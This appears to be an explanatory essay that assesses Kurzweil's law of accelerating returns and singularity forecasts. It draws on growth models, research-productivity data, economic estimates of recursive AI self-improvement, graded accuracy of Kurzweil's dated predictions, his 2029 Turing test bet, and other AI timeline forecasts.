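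Moravec's equations still lead to infinity under much weaker assumptions. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) showed that if a quantity grows at a rate proportional to its own size raised to the power 1 + 1/n, it becomes infinite at t = n. With a starting doubling time of two years, the quantity becomes infinite after 29 years if the exponent is 1.1, and after 290 years if it is 1.01. In the second case, the quantity would be only about 13 percent above an ordinary exponential after 14 years. Whether an equation eventually reaches infinity can therefore matter very little for the next few decades.

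Kurzweil objects to infinite growth because matter and energy are finite. This is a good reason to expect all of these equations to fail eventually, but it doesn't favour W log W, which also exceeds any finite limit if it continues long enough. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil claims that innovations multiply one another's effects. Moravec starts from the same claim, and taken literally it leads to the infinity Kurzweil wants to avoid.

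### Each round takes time

These equations treat feedback as continuous, but researchers have to design, train and test an AI system before it can help with its successor. Ord therefore models the process as a series of rounds. He calls the length of a round the generation time and works out what it would take to reach infinity:

1. After any finite number of rounds, ability is still finite, however much each round adds.
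2. To reach infinity by some date, the process therefore has to complete infinitely many rounds before that date.
3. Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period only if they get shorter fast enough for their lengths to have a finite sum.
4. The gains also have to add up without limit, or ability would approach a ceiling.

By Ord's theorem, ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the total length of all the rounds is finite and the total gain is infinite. If the rounds shrink too slowly for their total length to be finite, larger gains can't make up for it.

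For example, suppose the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. All the rounds together take 24 months, so ability passes every finite level by month 24, even if each system is only one unit better than the last. Now suppose instead that round n takes 12/n months, so the first four rounds take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. Ten rounds take about 35 months and a thousand take about 90, but the total keeps rising without limit. Ability is then finite at every date, even if each round multiplies it by a million.

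The theorem's dividing line is too sharp to locate in real data. If round n took 12/n^1.01 months instead of 12/n, infinitely many rounds would fit into about 100 years. Yet the first thousand rounds would take 87 months instead of 90, a difference far too small to measure reliably. Ord accepts that measurements can't settle what happens close to the line.

His distinction between generation time and doubling time is more useful in practice. Suppose every round takes a year, and ability doubles in the first, quadruples in the second and rises sixteenfold in the third. The doubling time falls from 12 months to six and then to three. The generation time, which is the length of a round, stays at a year, so ability remains finite at every date. A shrinking doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it is hyperbolic, which would mean reaching infinity at a finite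 date.

Ord shows that if each generation takes the same time and adds an amount proportional to the square of current ability, growth is double exponential. This gives Kurzweil a better argument for double exponential growth than his comparison with the internet. The same rule produces hyperbolic growth when feedback is continuous. A minimum generation time is therefore enough to prevent growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, even without assuming a limit on the amount of matter in the universe.

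There is probably a minimum time that each round of improvement can take. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades, and developing a better method of pretraining takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the underlying model doesn't change. He thinks progress might speed up while machines replace slow human steps, then settle into faster exponential growth once the rounds can't get much shorter, and finally level off. This could still be very disruptive. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, people would have to deal with ten years of progress every year.

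### Ideas get harder to find

Solomonoff's series and Moravec's equation both leave out the growing research effort needed to sustain the same rate of progress, which economists have measured. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared the growth of research effort with the improvements it produced in many industries. They found that keeping up the usual doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the paper, reports that research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8 percent a year, a rate at which it halves about every ten years.

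Chip designers' computers improved enormously over the same period, yet each researcher contributed only about an eighteenth as much as before, so the better tools did not make up for harder problems. Some of the extra effort went into other goals, such as lower power use, so the comparison may exaggerate the decline, but it is hard to explain an eighteenfold change that way. Moore's law stayed exponential because companies kept hiring, and the feedback from better computers was too weak to sustain it alone.

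Charles Jones, one of the paper's authors, had proposed an equation in 1995 that describes this balance:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. As in Davidson's model of AI research, which builds on this equation, λ allows for duplicated work and β for rising difficulty. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δL^λ / A^β

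Technology's growth rate rises with the number of researchers and falls as technology improves. If the number of researchers is fixed, progress slows. If it grows at a steady rate, technology's growth rate settles at λ/β times that rate.

The chip data give a rough estimate of how quickly progress gets harder. The number of researchers rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 15 percent more researchers than the one before. The table applies that figure to a chip technology that starts with a doubling time of two years. It assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast.

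| Change in research labour with each doubling of density | Length of the next doubling | Doubling time after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% longer | 8 years |
| Rises 15% | The same | 2 years |
| Doubles | 43% shorter | 3 days |

The last row assumes that machines do all the research and that their number or speed doubles whenever the density of chips does. This is Ord's version of Solomonoff's series, with rising difficulty added. The doubling times add up to 4.7 years instead of four, so harder ideas delay the point of infinite progress by only 0.7 years. The findings of Bloom and colleagues are good evidence that human research doesn't accelerate by itself, but they don't rule out acceleration once machines supply the labour.

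The case for that row is weak for other reasons. Nobody can design a new generation of chips, equip a factory and make the chips in three days, however many researchers are available. Chip research also needs equipment and materials whose supply doesn't double when computers get faster. Improving AI software avoids most of the delay in factories, so recent work concentrates on software.

### The threshold for AI research

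In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists tried to calculate whether AI is near self-sustaining acceleration (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). At that point, AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed.

Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when AI companies need half as much computing to train a model of the same ability. For growth to be faster than exponential, a 1 percent gain in efficiency must speed up further improvement by more than 1 percent. If the effect is exactly 1 percent, growth is exponential. If it is smaller, progress slows unless people add more resources. In Jones's equation with AI doing all the research, the same threshold is crossed when λ is greater than β.

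To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues put three figures together:

- Both efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year, so they assume that doubling the effort eventually doubles efficiency.
- Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points.
- For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must then double research effort. That takes an increase of about 15 percent per point, compounded continuously.

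They put the actual gain at about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by a little under 50 percent, about half of what the threshold requires.

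Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. On these figures, a 1 percent gain in efficiency from any other source eventually leads to a further 0.56 percent through the loop, then another 0.32 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent. AI could therefore more than double the rate of progress that people and chips would otherwise sustain, but progress would still slow if the supply of people and chips stopped growing.

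The estimate is very sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. The paper lists several published estimates, and each gives a different threshold if research effort still triples every year:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | No |
| 3-fold | 15% | No |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | No |
| 10-fold | 7% | Yes |

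Anson Ho of Epoch AI made the tenfold estimate in 2026, and it covers all stages of training, not only pretraining. If it is right, the loop may already be strong enough. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold.

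Averaging over 16 points also doesn't show when the gain occurred. If the whole fourfold increase came with the latest nine points, the recent gain per point would reach the threshold. The economists think the effect per point is probably rising, because early chatbots gave researchers much less help than coding agents do. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

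### What AI companies report

Most evidence about AI's effect on AI research comes from companies that sell AI. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a DeepLearning.AI article, repeats Anthropic's own figure that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of its coding agent. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the average engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

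Neither figure measures how fast AI improves. Programs that write long code can raise the number of lines without making the result more useful, and engineers spend some of the time they save checking the code. The reported benefit is also smaller when the measure is closer to useful work. Lines of code rose eightfold, but staff estimated only a fourfold gain in productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues consider even that very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

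If the survey is closer to the truth than the fourfold figure, the loop is much weaker. Spread over the same 16 points, gains of 1.4 to 2 times would make AI progress about 15 to 40 percent faster in the long run. Anthropic has also reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its AI progress, which fits this range, though that too is the company's own assessment. Even a lasting doubling would not by itself show that the loop had passed the threshold, because researchers would also need to know whether the rate kept rising without more people and chips.

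Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those its researchers had made when facing the same decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers in 64 percent of cases in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. This suggests that AI has begun to help with judgement as well as coding. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and choosing well at one point in a project is easier than running the whole project.

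METR has studied a public contest in which people try to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain, mostly because they spent so much time on ideas that failed. At that rate, the full improvement took roughly 5,600 hours, or almost three years of full-time work for one person. METR gave six AI models the already optimized program and up to $10,000 each to improve it further, but AI agents had so far made only small contributions.

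The contest is closer to real AI research than a count of lines of code is, and outsiders can check the results. It is an unusually hard starting point, because dozens of contestants had already found the easy improvements. Agents might do better on a company's newer programs, where easier improvements remain. But those would also run out, so the contest may be a better guide to what happens later in a feedback loop.

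### Could the acceleration last?

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the lower branches. The robot can clear those quickly, but people still have to pick the high ones. A company might therefore see a burst of progress when it starts using agents, even if the agents can't keep it up.

A burst can also end because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose two stages of training each use half of the computing, and agents can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that stage's computing to zero, the total falls by half, so efficiency only doubles. Acceleration can continue only if agents start to improve the other stage too.

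Computing power for experiments may be the tightest limit. The economists cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. If every promising idea needs a large test, a million AI researchers would mostly wait for the same chips. They could choose better experiments, but nobody has reliable data on how far good judgement can replace computing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the nine, tried in 2025 to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for chips, but their results were inconclusive.

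Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful, as the transformer did. Past gains in efficiency may therefore overstate what software research could achieve with a fixed supply of chips. People who think software progress can speed itself up can answer that researchers looked for methods suited to large machines because they expected to have them. With fewer chips, they might have found other methods.

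Data is a related problem, because AI systems improve most easily at tasks where a program can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. Agents that are good at those tasks could make training more efficient and produce successors that are even better at them. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. It could be very fast inside AI companies without speeding up the wider economy or making AI much better at work that has no clear measure of success.

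Kurzweil's second feedback loop, through money, could relieve some of these limits. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for chips, data and experiments. This loop adds to the software loop, so the two together could pass the threshold even if neither did alone. The economists' full condition includes five more quantities, among them how much economic output or company revenue rises with AI ability. They calibrate only the simpler model, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Those loops depend on factories and power stations, which take time to build.

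The effect of a new model on research would be easier to measure than most of these quantities. An AI company could randomly assign similar research teams to use its newest model or the previous one, give them the same number of chips, and compare how much each team improves training efficiency. If the gain per index point rose above the threshold and stayed there for several generations of models, that would be strong evidence for self-sustaining acceleration. If it rose at first and then fell as agents used up the easier improvements, that would support the apple-picking model.

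## How the dated predictions have turned out

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the years 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in short, checkable statements. The first two dates have passed. Kurzweil and several groups of volunteers have graded the forecasts for 2009, and their scores differ widely.

### Who graded the predictions, and how

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 percent that his admirers often quote. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years, which he considered fair because he had made the forecasts by decade.

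Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted people other than Kurzweil to judge Kurzweil's forecasts. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine people answered him directly, and others took part through Youtopia, a volunteering site. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

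| Graders | Forecasts for | Statements | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's direct volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers of 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Armstrong divided the text into 25 more statements than Kurzweil did, but this difference explains only a small part of the gap between their scores. If all 25 were false and Kurzweil was right about the 127 he counted as correct, the score would still be 74 percent.

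The graders' scores differ mostly because they had different standards for calling a prediction true. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. He also marked his prediction about displays that project images onto the eye correct, because the US Army had some and Japanese companies were selling others. One reader of Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil calls a thing "common" as soon as anyone can buy it.

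IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* makes the same complaint about a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010. He meant that tiny processors would be built into everyday objects, which was already happening, but a listener who took him literally would have expected something much stranger.

The volunteers made mistakes too. Some may not have known about products that existed, and critics sometimes graded too early. For example, Kurzweil had predicted telephones that translate speech. He admits that nobody could buy one in June 2009, but by December several phone apps could translate speech.

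Counting statements separately also gives odd results when they depend on one another. Kurzweil predicted that cars would use intelligent roads for long trips, though most local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting that most local roads would not change. With the forecasts for 2019, separate counting worked against him. The five statements that the volunteers unanimously judged false all concerned virtual presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and artificial touch that feels real, so they are closer to one mistake than five.

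The volunteers gave their highest marks for 2019 to the predictions that society would still have an underclass and that privacy would remain a political issue despite strong encryption. The privacy prediction was a good one to make in 1999. But neither prediction depends much on how fast technology improves, so their accuracy is little evidence for or against the law of accelerating returns.

Some readers have suggested that Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If he is always ten years early, his forecasts for 2019 should mostly come true by 2029, but if change takes twice as long as he expects, that won't happen until 2039.

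### Five claims from the 2001 essay

The 2001 essay makes fewer dated claims, but several are specific enough to check against measurements.

| Claim | Kind | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law ends by 2019 | Hardware | Growth in transistor counts slowed but did not stop | Too early |
| A supercomputer matches the brain (2 × 10¹⁶ cps) by 2010 | Hardware | Supercomputers reached this speed in 2012–2013 | Two or three years late |
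| A personal computer matches it around 2020 | Hardware | The fastest gaming card of 2020 did about 3 × 10¹⁴ simple operations a second | About 70 times too slow |
| Computers read and understand text by the 2010s | Software | Programs matched people on a narrow test in 2018 and handled most kinds of text by about 2023 | A few years late |
| Robots the size of blood cells scan the brain by around 2030 | Nanotechnology and biology | Nobody has built one | Very unlikely |

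Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 because transistor features would be only a few atoms wide and chip makers could not print finer lines. Around 2019, chip makers began volume production with extreme ultraviolet light, which prints finer lines. The number of transistors on the largest single piece of silicon in Nvidia's AI processors rose from 21 billion in 2017 to 104 billion in 2024, doubling about every three years. If Moore's law requires a doubling every two years, it has arguably ended, but the method of making chips that Kurzweil expected to run out is still improving.

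His supercomputer forecast came close. He relied partly on IBM's Blue Gene, which he expected to do 10¹⁵ calculations a second by 2005. It reached a little over a quarter of that speed, and another IBM machine was the first to pass 10¹⁵, in 2008. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 2010 did about 2.6 × 10¹⁵. Supercomputers reached the brain-scale figure soon afterwards, partly because governments were willing to spend more on their largest machines.

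Larger budgets could not help the forecast for personal computers in this way, and it failed badly. *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a critic's blog post, compares a similar prediction from the 1999 book with an expensive Apple desktop that did 11 trillion calculations a second, about 1,800 times slower than predicted. That comparison is too harsh because it counts precise calculations, while Kurzweil had less precise ones in mind.

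In 2001, Kurzweil predicted when computers would be able to read with understanding. Whether he was right depends on what counts as understanding. In January 2018, programs from Microsoft and Alibaba scored slightly higher than people on a test in which the answer to each question is a phrase in a short passage. But researchers had found the year before that adding one misleading sentence to the passage made many such programs fail. Large language models later answered questions about almost any text. Programs could barely do this when Kurzweil made his prediction, so an error of a few years is small.

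Kurzweil's nanotechnology prediction could still come true in the next few years, but only with an extraordinary breakthrough. In December 2025, engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan presented a swimming robot, about 200 by 300 micrometres in size, with its own computer and sensors. It is far too large to fit in a capillary, which is less than 10 micrometres wide. Kurzweil also expected scientists to be able to map every neuron and connection in a human brain during the 2020s. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many.

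Predictions about software did best, and those about biology and nanotechnology did worst. One reader of Armstrong's first assessment noticed the same pattern in the longer list of predictions for 2019. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had recently become good, while carbon nanotube chips were far from being ready to sell.

Kurzweil's best data describe hardware, and the software did not come from brain scans as he had expected. He deserves credit for expecting machines to learn to read, but much of the method he used to predict it was wrong.

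### The bet on 2029

Kurzweil's most important open prediction is that machines will match human intelligence by 2029. He published it in 1999, and Origo's *Megvan a dátum* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that he still holds to it. The article also says that scientists in 1999 thought it would take at least another hundred years.

Kurzweil also has a bet on his prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. In their *Bet 1* (2002), Kapor predicts that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and with people, and tries to tell which is which. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

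The bet uses a demanding version of the test. According to the rules quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must match or beat that of two of the people. *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) leaves the remaining details to a committee.

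Kurzweil has not claimed success on weak evidence. In 2014 contest organizers announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that pretended to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil was unconvinced and expected a long period of dubious claims.

A much better result came in 2025, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. Nearly 300 people took part in about 1,000 rounds.

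| System | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a shy young person who knows internet slang | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play the same character | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was given the right instructions, judges in Jones and Bergen's study picked it as the human more often than they picked the real people. This showed that judges can't reliably recognize a good language model in five minutes. The bet gives a judge two hours with each candidate, long enough to return to earlier answers, teach the candidate something new and check whether its life story is consistent.

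Even two hours of conversation would test a model's ability to imitate people as well as its intelligence. Judges could identify a model if its answers showed too much knowledge or came too fast, so it would have to hide abilities that people lack. Kapor could therefore win if companies saw no reason to train a model to pass as human, even if their systems could do most human work.

Forecasters on the site Metaculus expect Kurzweil to win. In October 2025, they gave a probability of 85 percent on Matthew Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). Their median date for an AI to pass a similar long test with informed judges was May 2029, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from late 2026 to late 2033.

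### Kurzweil's date and other forecasts

Other forecasts of human-level AI range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because they describe different events. In a 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2,778 researchers estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts a similar question for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

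The AI Futures Project's forecasts are among the earliest. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, reported dates only slightly earlier than before. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80 percent of the speed-up.

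| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 |
| Kurzweil | Machines match human intelligence | 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well on exam questions and programming problems | 2032 |
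| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The wording of a survey question can affect a forecast more than the forecaster's view of AI does. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Their date for every task had been 2060 in a survey one year earlier. Kurzweil has kept the same date for 27 years, while the experts' dates have moved closer to his.

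The earliest forecasts also change quickly. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three authors, gave only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November change, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he still puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* points out that METR relied on a measure of ability that Anthropic uses internally and on data that outsiders can't check.

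Kurzweil's date now looks plausible, though most researchers in 1999 did not think so. But his claim is less precise than the bet. A system could pass the Turing test in 2029 and still be unable to run a laboratory or repair a roof, and people would then disagree about whether he was right.

### Vinge's window and the year 2045

*How's that Singularity coming along?* quotes Vinge's 1993 forecast that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. By 2023 no system had come close to exceeding human intelligence in general, though someone could argue that the means already existed. Vinge also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He added these fixed dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years.

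The first half of this forecast was correct, but it was easy to get right. The second half is still open, with four years left. Vinge, who died in 2024, will have been right if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, but probably wrong if the surveys are accurate.

Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is much harder to check. He expects that by then tiny robots in the capillaries will connect the brain to computers elsewhere. Surgeons can already put electrodes in the brain, and they can insert one experimental device through a vein without opening the skull. But that device has only 16 electrodes, and it sits in a large blood vessel. Kurzweil's predictions about robots small enough for capillaries have been his least accurate.

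Recent growth in price-performance also no longer supports Kurzweil's calculation for 2045. If it continues at 49 percent a year, $1,000 will not buy the 10²⁶ calculations per second he expected by the mid-2040s until about 2093. Kurzweil could reply that human-level AI in 2029 will speed everything up. That may be true, but the date would then depend on feedback from AI rather than on the historical trend.

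AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* also notes that Kurzweil expected human-level machines long before 2045, and that it is unclear why they would not transform society as soon as they arrived. It adds that he counts the computers made in one year when he should count all the computers in use. This error is small. If production doubles every year, all the computers ever made have only about twice the power of the latest year's output, so correcting the error moves the date by a year.

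### Is the singularity always twenty years away?

Sceptics often say that people predict such events will happen just in time for them to see. The writer Kevin Kelly called this the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds into computers tended to expect the technology around the time they turned 70.

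Kurzweil has a personal interest in his dates. He was born in 1948, so he would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. He expects that by the early 2030s medicine will lengthen people's lives faster than they age, which would let him live to see the later dates.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) compared 95 dated predictions of human-level AI with the forecasters' ages and found no general tendency to place its arrival near the end of the forecaster's expected life. But more than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Forecasters may favor this range because it is soon enough to be interesting but too far away for anyone to check quickly.

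The Australian economist John Quiggin jokes about this pattern in the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed* (19 October 2026), which compares superhuman AI to fusion power, also always 20 years away. The joke fits many forecasters better than it fits Kurzweil, who hasn't postponed his singularity. It was 40 years away when his book came out in 2005, and it is now 19 years away.

Most of Quiggin's post is a review of that book, first published as *Singularity draft review* (2005). He was unimpressed by the chapters on biology and nanotechnology, and complained that his copy had taken six weeks to arrive from America, as long as it would have taken in his great-grandfather's day. These doubts have held up well. He was less accurate about computers, seeing no sign in 2005 that their improvement was slowing, although processor clock speeds had just stopped rising quickly. A reader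 corrected him when he reprinted the review as *Singularity review repost* (2012).

Quiggin did take Kurzweil's argument from Moore's law seriously, and he proposed a test of whether cheap computing would transform the economy. It depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, meaning roughly how much more people buy, in percent, when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose the price halves:

- With an elasticity of 1.5, people buy 2.8 times as much computing and spend 41 percent more on it. Computing takes up a growing share of the economy, and the economy's growth rate moves towards that of computers.
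- With an elasticity of 0.5, people buy only 1.4 times as much and spend 29 percent less. Computing becomes almost free, and the rest of the economy carries on as before.

The share has been steady for decades, which requires an elasticity very close to 1. Quiggin calls this a knife-edge because a small change either way would eventually lead to a very different economy. He says it might last because in some problems, such as weather forecasting, each equal improvement requires multiplying the amount of computing, so even exponentially cheaper computers bring only steady gains.

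In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (late November 2026), Quiggin applies this to the AI boom. If superintelligent agents arrive, AI could take over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, while companies lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He finds the second outcome slightly more plausible at present but says nobody can be sure. His view has a clearer test than the comparison with fusion, since it would count in Kurzweil's favour if spending on AI kept rising quickly while its price fell.

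### A sound method or many vague predictions?

Vague wording explains Kurzweil's score of 86 percent better than it explains his actual record. The volunteers found most of his statements clear enough to grade. In 2013, 59 percent of their grades were plainly true or plainly false, and only about a tenth were "cannot decide". In 2020, about half were plainly false. Many of the predictions were therefore easy to prove wrong, which vague predictions usually are not.

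A better objection is that someone who makes hundreds of predictions will get some right. Armstrong thought that even 30 percent was well above chance because many of the predictions were so specific, and he called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". But nobody knows how an informed person would have scored in 1999. A hit rate also means little without some measure of how bold the predictions were. In *futurist predictions*, Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100 percent, which Caplan got mostly by making cautious predictions and betting against other people's bad ones.

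One of Armstrong's readers suggested a good measure of this kind. He had read Kurzweil's 1999 book at school and marked in the margins which predictions he believed. If enough people had done the same, researchers could check whether the predictions most readers doubted came true.

The method has had some successes. In the 1980s Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. Chess programs and supercomputers had both been improving at a measurable rate, and he extended the trend by about a decade. He did worse when he assumed that a trend in chips would produce a particular product by a particular year, especially one that people would have to wear or doctors would have to implant.

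If human-level AI arrives by 2029, that prediction would count for more than all of Kurzweil's correct predictions about portable computers, because he named the year three decades ahead, when few experts agreed. His hardware forecast would still look far too optimistic. He wrote in 2001 that $1,000 would buy as much computing as a thousand human brains by 2030, but at the present rate of improvement it will buy about a sixteenth of the computing of one brain.
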